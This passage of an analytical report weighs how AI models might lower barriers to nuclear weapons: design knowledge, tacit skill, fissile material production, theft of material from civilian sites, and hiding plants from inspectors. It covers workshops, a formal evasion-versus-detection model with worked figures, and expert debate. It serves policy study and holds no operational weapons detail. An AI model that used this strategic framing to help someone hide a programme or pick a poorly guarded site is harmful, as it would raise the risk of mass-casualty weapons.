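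The government also gave away part of the secret by warning people. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades to encryption and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and companies then coordinated their statements to calm the public. Foreign researchers now know that there is something to find, just as every physicist after Hiroshima knew that a bomb was possible.

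Officials had little choice, because people will not replace their encryption unless someone tells them it is weak. Replacement also gives this secret an end date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and once everyone else has done so, the findings will threaten little except old messages that someone has stored. A delay of a year or two could therefore be very valuable, even if secrecy is bound to fail eventually. Nuclear weapons designs have no such end date, because no upgrade makes a city safe from a bomb. Biology falls in between, since a vaccine can make a particular virus much less dangerous, but developing one and vaccinating most of the world takes far longer than updating software.

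## Expert judgement and formal models: which nuclear barriers AI weakens

Nobody has published a test of whether AI models help people build nuclear weapons, so current estimates come from specialists' arguments, a few workshops and one formal model. The specialists often have different actors in mind. A government that wants a secret arsenal has to produce fissile material and hide the plants that make it, while a terrorist group would have to steal the material. AI might help one of them much more than the other.

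In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) make the most developed case for worry. They argue that AI may soon replace many of the skilled people a government needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. Montgomery, the political scientist who argued that A. Q. Khan's network slowed its own customers, expects AI to make little difference overall.

### Secrecy and design knowledge

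Companies train models to be good at all of science because that makes the models useful to more customers. Allison and Herzog point out that a model built for drug discovery will therefore also have some competence in the physics and engineering of weapons, even if nobody intended it. They add that simulation software, much of it free or commercially available, can replace some of the physical tests that might reveal a weapons programme. Zhang and Henderson have a similar worry about legal secrecy, that a model might reconstruct classified details from public texts.

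Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who formerly worked for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, doubts that AI will change which countries get the bomb. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he argues that AI can speed up weapons design only if it has plenty of data on how real weapons performed. The United States has the most, and Russia, Britain and France have some, so "the rich will get richer". His one possible exception is China, which has money and computers but less test data. It could advance quickly if it obtained more data or resumed full-scale testing.

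Long's argument fits advanced warheads better than a first bomb. The three physicists in the Livermore experiment had no test data and still produced an apparently usable design. If newcomers needed only about three person-years for this, an AI model that did it overnight would save very little of the work in a programme that also needs a reactor and hundreds of staff.

AI weakens one barrier to building a crude bomb, but that barrier was already low. Keeping test data secret is still a real barrier to building an advanced one. The bigger danger to that secrecy may be a model that helps someone break into the computers where the data are stored.

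### Skill

Allison and Herzog make their boldest claim about tacit knowledge. They think models may guide less experienced staff through the work, and that in the worst case the best systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. They cite no test of this on nuclear work.

Montgomery's general objection is that technology usually spreads as devices and written instructions, without the skill needed to use them. Complicated technology makes this worse, because mistakes are easy to make and hard to diagnose. AI models have a related problem because they learn from what people have recorded. No model could have looked up the impurity that Fogbank needed, because the original workers did not know it mattered.

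The biological evidence supports the objection less than it appears to. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models seemed to help novices most with growing cells, which is largely a manual skill. But biologists have described that skill in many papers and videos, and weapons laboratories do not publish comparable material about their work. Models are therefore more likely to help a nuclear programme with ordinary engineering, which is well documented, than with the skills specific to warheads.

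A good enough model might also reason from test results to diagnose a fault that nobody has written about. The rocket developers in Yemen hoped for this when they asked Claude why their test had failed. If models become reliable at this, they could replace part of what an experienced colleague provides, but someone would still have to build the device and take the measurements.

### Making fissile material

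Allison and Herzog also expect models to advise on enrichment, reactors and processing used fuel. They are particularly concerned about AI combined with 3D printing. A country that could print parts for its plants would not have to import them, so export controls would be less of an obstacle.

Montgomery answers that printing good parts takes skill and expensive machines, and that exporting countries already control some of the metal powders. Orders for those powders could alert intelligence agencies, as orders for certain aluminium tubes once did. He also observes that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Heat probably helped outsiders find Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea.

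If Kemp is right that most countries could already build basic centrifuges, AI has few technical barriers left to remove. It could still reduce the time and the number of engineers a country needs, and a shorter project would give inspectors less time to notice it. These savings would help a terrorist group much less, because it would still need a plant, a large supply of uranium and somewhere to hide both. Allison and Herzog themselves accept that physics and the flow of material put "hard stops" on what AI can do.

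### Guarding the material that exists

A thief would not need to produce nuclear material. In the second half of 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops on theft and sabotage for AI developers and international nuclear security experts. Each organisation published a report. In the Vienna report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) describe their findings as independent, but the Forum paid for the workshops and both reports draw on the same discussions, so the reports' agreement counts as one piece of evidence.

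The organisers left weapons design aside for two reasons. They could make little progress on it without classified information. They also reasoned that a non-state group might be able to build a crude bomb from public information, so its main obstacle is getting the material.

Arithmetic supports this choice. For the invented group with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting fissile material and a 50 per cent chance of working out a design, perfect design advice could at most double the overall chance of success. Help with theft that raised the chance of getting the material to 1 per cent would increase the overall chance tenfold.

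The experts considered the most serious outcomes to be the theft of enough material for a bomb and sabotage that released a lot of radiation. They generally agreed that a model would be most useful to an attacker in choosing a target and planning. The nuclear industry and its regulators publish a great deal about civilian plants, and most people could not make sense of it without help. According to the Forum, AI is more likely to make familiar threats worse than to create new ones.

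Some participants doubted that the newest models add much even there, since older software could already search large collections of data. Anyone attacking one of the most sensitive sites would probably also have to get inside, past several independent layers of guards, barriers and computer security designed so that no single failure lets an intruder through. AI might help an attacker find a poorly protected site, but that is much less help than a way past strong defences would be.

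Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear security community, rather than AI companies, will have to do most of the work of reducing these risks. Their reasons are good, although the conclusion is convenient for the industry body that funded the workshops. Anyone can strip the protections from an open-weight model, and AI companies cannot learn the secret details of every plant. Operators could respond by publishing less, although people who live near a reactor have a legitimate interest in knowing how safe it is.

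The workshops covered only civilian sites, which hold little of the world's highly enriched uranium. They also focused on attackers who would steal material, so their findings have little bearing on governments that could make their own.

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, hosted more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. They mostly discussed AI in the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. Participants thought AI might be less risky in weapons research than in advising leaders during a crisis. That comparison applies to countries that already have nuclear weapons, and it does not mean that AI-assisted weapons design by anyone else would be safe.

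A larger meeting followed in April at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. More than 100 people attended, including staff from AI companies, the American national laboratories and several foreign ministries, according to *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) lists seven principles that the organisers adopted after the meeting. One is that AI must strengthen and "never erode" the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons. This principle is hard to disagree with, but it does not identify which barriers need the most attention.

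### AI's demand for electricity

AI could also affect the material barrier even if nobody asks a model about weapons. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and technology companies have become interested in keeping old reactors open and getting new designs built faster. The CounterPunch opinion article *AI and Nuclear Proliferation* links this demand to renewed enthusiasm for nuclear power. It also describes an Energy Department proposal to use AI in designing, licensing and manufacturing reactors.

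More reactors do not necessarily mean more material usable in a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched far below weapons level. Some new designs would use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which takes much less work to bring to weapons grade than natural uranium does. The link between reactors and bomb material is most direct if companies accept the American government's offer of surplus plutonium for reactor fuel.

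The Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) calls fears about exporting the next generation of reactors valid but "highly overstated". It argues that existing institutions and technology make it extremely difficult to turn these reactors into weapons if new nuclear countries keep their sites secure and accept strong IAEA safeguards. Much of the dispute is about whether they will.

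Regulators can still influence designs before anyone builds them. The announcement for the National Academies' October 2026 webinar, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, describes growing interest in planning for inspection and security earlier in the design process and suggests that AI could help compare the options.

AI's electricity demand could therefore plausibly lead more companies and countries to handle sensitive material, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Any estimate would have to separate AI from climate policy, energy security and other reasons for building reactors. It would also depend on which designs succeed, since a few reactors that use plutonium fuel might spread more weapons-relevant material than a hundred conventional ones.

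### Detection

The IAEA is better at checking declared material than at finding secret plants, so AI could help most by narrowing the search. Analysts use it to scan satellite images and look for suspicious patterns in trade, shipping and financial records. The body preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying similar methods to camera footage and remote monitoring. Even without sophisticated AI, outside analysts have found new missile fields in the Gobi desert using commercial satellite images.

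False alarms are a smaller problem in searching for hidden enrichment plants than in filtering chatbot conversations. Suppose a system examines 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which hides an enrichment plant, and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. It would produce about 100 false alarms. Analysts could check that many against other images and intelligence, although sending inspectors into any buildings that still looked suspicious would require the host government's consent.

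Montgomery is cautious about these tools. In one trial, a system that searched news articles for signs of weapons work missed cases that experts already knew about. That report dates from 2021, so it is weak evidence about today's models. His other concerns hold up better. A government is unlikely to accept an accusation based on a system that cannot explain its reasoning, and someone hiding a programme can use AI to spread false images and documents. As satellites improve, countries also learn which kinds of building outsiders can find.

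Some stages of a weapons programme may remain hard to detect however good the software becomes. Producing fissile material usually takes large plants or releases traces that instruments can pick up, but a small laboratory can do much of the final work on a weapon. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, and they would lose their best chance of a warning if a country obtained it unnoticed.

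Institutions may also be slow to use what already works. Allison and Herzog argue that detection has improved mainly in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to stronger inspection powers, and the exposure of Khan's network led to closer analysis of trade. New tools can go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty and agencies check that the results are reliable. Diplomats have made little progress on AI in the main nuclear treaty, the NPT. According to Herzog and colleagues, negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft at the treaty's 2026 review conference.

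### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog model this contest with a Relative Advantage Index, a score for how well countries can hide a weapons programme minus a score for how well others can detect one. They set evasion at 20 and detection at 50 in 2025, so the index starts at minus 30. The points have no unit, but a positive index means that countries trying to hide a programme have the advantage.

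Detection rises in steps, while evasion follows an S-shaped curve that is steep at first and levels off at 120. In the slowest scenario, "Limited AI", the evasion score after t years is 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)). Detection gains five points in year 3 and four more in year 7. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Evasion | Detection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 |
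| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 |

Evasion overtakes detection after about 6.3 years and stays ahead for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade. To estimate the resulting risk, Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced countries has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 programmes a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. They also assume that the chance of discovery never falls below 10 per cent, so about 90 per cent of attempts go undetected once evasion is clearly ahead.

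The expected number of undetected programmes is therefore roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7, or 0.17. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 per cent.

The other scenarios change how fast evasion improves. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", a large early investment that improves detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The chances below are theirs, and the overtaking times follow from their formulas.

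| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Evasion overtakes detection | The same with the moonshot | Chance of an undetected programme in ten years | The same with the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 10.3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 7.2 years | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 33% | 32% |

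The investment hardly helps in the fastest scenario because evasion still overtakes detection only about four months later than it would have otherwise. In the slowest scenario the investment appears to remove nearly all the risk, partly because the calculation stops at ten years. Evasion would overtake detection about four months after that cutoff unless governments kept improving their tools.

Those figures assume that countries do not become more interested in the bomb when a weapons programme becomes easier to hide. In another version of the model, attempts rise to as much as four times their original number once evasion is far ahead of detection. The chance of an undetected programme then reaches 76 per cent with Transformative AI (59 per cent with the moonshot) and 30 per cent with Disruptive AI, but does not change with Limited AI. The researchers conclude that if AI improves very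 quickly, governments should put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

### How much the numbers mean

Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, or aid to thinking, rather than a prediction. They set most of its numbers to values they judged plausible. The model also leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which they acknowledge are crucial to a real decision to build a bomb. They have published an interactive version in which readers can try other assumptions.

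The growth rates are the weakest part. The slow rate is based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the middle one on computer chips and the interval between two OpenAI models, and the fast one on AI abilities that double about every seven months. None of these measures how well a country can hide a weapons programme, and improvements in AI's engineering ability do not make an enrichment plant proportionally harder to detect.

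By late 2026 the slow scenario looks outdated as a description of AI. It assumes that AI systems level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, but unreleased systems have since found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. This does not make the fast scenario right, because the formal model depends on how quickly evasion improves rather than how quickly AI does.

The ceiling of 120 matters at least as much. Allison and Herzog use it to represent the physical limits on handling material, but it is more than twice the initial detection score. They therefore assume that evasion can eventually overtake detection at today's level despite those limits, although whether AI can make a plant hard to find is the main point in dispute. They varied the ceiling in their own tests, for example by raising it to 140, but lowering it to 40 would reverse their conclusion. Detection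 would then stay ahead in every scenario, and the ten-year risk would be below 1 per cent however fast AI improved.

The model's starting point is also doubtful. An index of minus 30 gives a detection probability above 99.99 per cent, although Allison and Herzog say they chose the settings to match the IAEA's target of about 90 per cent. Iraq, Iran and Syria all hid nuclear work for a time. If detection is weaker in practice than in the model, some of the risk attributed to future AI already exists.

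Allison and Herzog also overstate the benefit of raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10 to 15 per cent. They write that this would halve the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent. The formula makes that number proportional to the share of attempts that escape discovery, which would fall from 90 to 85 per cent. Their finding about timing is more robust. When evasion is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years can reduce the risk more than doubling its size would.

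### Why the net effect might be small

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. During diffusion, new users gain access to it, and during adoption, they put it into regular use. Integration means changing existing systems to include it. During stabilisation, other governments try to contain or reverse its effects. Progress can fail at any stage.

The diffusion stage is easy for AI, since anyone can download an open-weight model. Adoption is harder because it takes people who can tell good advice from bad. Integration is harder still, because a weapons programme is a large system whose parts depend on one another. A programme designed around one way of producing material cannot easily switch to another, and bad management can waste a good tool. Montgomery adds that some governments never tried very hard. Sweden, Japan and several other countries explored nuclear weapons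 but stopped there, partly because they lacked a clear reason to continue.

Governments also tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and again after exposing Khan's network. Montgomery expects similar reactions if AI makes weapons much easier to build, and therefore thinks AI's net effect over time is likely to be small. The slow growth in the number of nuclear-armed countries supports this view.

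Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads differently from centrifuges. Businesses everywhere use it, so a government that starts a weapons programme will already have people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of the country's military drone operations. They also expect AI to improve faster than earlier technologies and to pass on some of the tacit knowledge that people could once learn only from other people.

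This answer is good on diffusion and much of adoption but weaker on integration. Racing a drone is close to what the Ukrainian army needed people to do, but using a chatbot at work is very different from running an enrichment plant. An AI model might also partly make up for a shortage of engineers, but it cannot give a programme competent managers.

Stabilisation may also work less well against AI than it did against Khan. His customers depended on suppliers whom intelligence agencies could follow and eventually infiltrate. A country that downloads a model needs no such supplier for advice, so agencies lose one source of warning. The country would still have to obtain equipment and materials, and Montgomery expects new clues to appear there.

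Timing could matter more than either side's long-run forecast. Governments let Khan's shipments to Libya run for about three years before stopping them. If AI let a country build a weapon before other governments reacted, later controls might again hold back other countries, but they would not undo that country's success. Montgomery himself counts only South Africa as having truly possessed nuclear weapons and given them up.
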